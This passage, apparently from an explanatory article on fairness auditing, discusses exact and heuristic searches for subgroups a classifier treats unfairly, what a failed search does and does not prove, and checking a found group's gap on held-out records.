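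To get this clarity, the auditor first has to divide age and income into bands, which can split a badly treated group. If the age bands are ten years wide and a classifier treats everyone from 50 to 69 badly, the search will evaluate them as two groups, each with only about half of the full size-weighted gap.

Exact search can also replace the heuristic auditor during training. Němeček and colleagues' solver proposes a classifier, searches for a group whose gap exceeds the limit, adds a constraint for that group and tries again. It never needed constraints for more than 47 groups, even when there were millions, because fixing the worst few usually brought the others under the limit too. The method is practical only for fairly simple classifiers, and each group search had a 5-minute time limit.

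### What does an unsuccessful search prove?

Once an auditor finds a badly treated group, anyone with the records can calculate the group's selection rate and confirm the gap in that data, whatever search method the auditor used. What an unsuccessful search proves, however, does depend on the method.

| Result of the search | What it proves about these records |
|---|---|
| Any method finds a group with a gap | The gap exists, and the largest gap is at least that big |
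| An exact search finishes | No group in the collection has a larger size-weighted gap than the one found |
| An exact search runs out of time | No group exceeds the highest limit among the remaining branches |
| A heuristic finds nothing | Nothing |

The third result can still be useful. If the best group found has a size-weighted gap of 0.012 and no remaining branch can exceed 0.018, the classifier meets a limit of 0.02 even though the search is incomplete.

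The last row follows from the hardness results. For the striped classifier, a fast method that rarely raises false alarms will almost always report that it found nothing, just as it would for a perfectly fair classifier. An auditor who tries several heuristics and finds nothing has some practical reassurance, especially if the same heuristics have found disparities in similar data, but that reassurance is based on experience and is not a proof.

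Even a completed exact search depends on the solver working correctly. Hsu and colleagues warn that commercial solvers are fast partly because they use rounding and complicated shortcuts, which can make them wrongly report that no solution exists. Building solvers that are fast and avoid this error was still a research problem in 2024. If the solver does find a group, the auditor can check that group directly without relying on the solver.

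### Checking the group on fresh records

A gap in the records may not exist in the population, and a better search algorithm is also better at finding groups whose gaps are due to chance.

Suppose a classifier selects half of all applicants at random, so that every true gap is zero. An auditor has 10,000 records with ten evenly split binary attributes, and searches 5,000 of them for the largest size-weighted gap among all 59,048 groups. The auditor would typically find a group containing 25% of those records, with an observed gap of about 0.036. The gap's 95% confidence interval, 0.012 to 0.060, excludes zero, but it is misleading because the auditor picked the group for its large gap.

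The auditor did not use the other 5,000 records to choose the group, so she can calculate its gap there and use an ordinary confidence interval without correcting for the 59,048 groups searched. The new estimate will probably be within 0.024 of zero. If the classifier did select members of this group 10 percentage points less often than average, the estimate would probably be between 0.076 and 0.124.

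Němeček and colleagues' training experiments show how much gaps can grow on new data. They trained classifiers on 10,000 records and tested them on another 10,000. On the training records, the size-weighted gaps in false positive rates stayed almost exactly within the limit, which was 0.01 for most datasets. When the training had covered combinations of attribute values, the largest gap on the test records was usually slightly above the limit, but mostly less than 1.5 times the limit. Part of this excess may be noise, because they searched again for the worst group on the test records instead of checking a group chosen beforehand.

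Splitting the data leaves fewer records in each half, so the search may miss a group it would have found in the full data, and a small group may have too few members in the second half for a useful estimate. If the search half contains only ten members of a group, the other half will probably contain about ten too. Setting a higher minimum group size for the search avoids choosing groups that the auditor can't test afterwards.

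The auditor can test several groups from the search on the second half of the data, but then has to correct for that number of tests. A correction for five tests is far milder than one for 59,048. Once the auditor has used the second half to guide another search, it is no longer fresh data.
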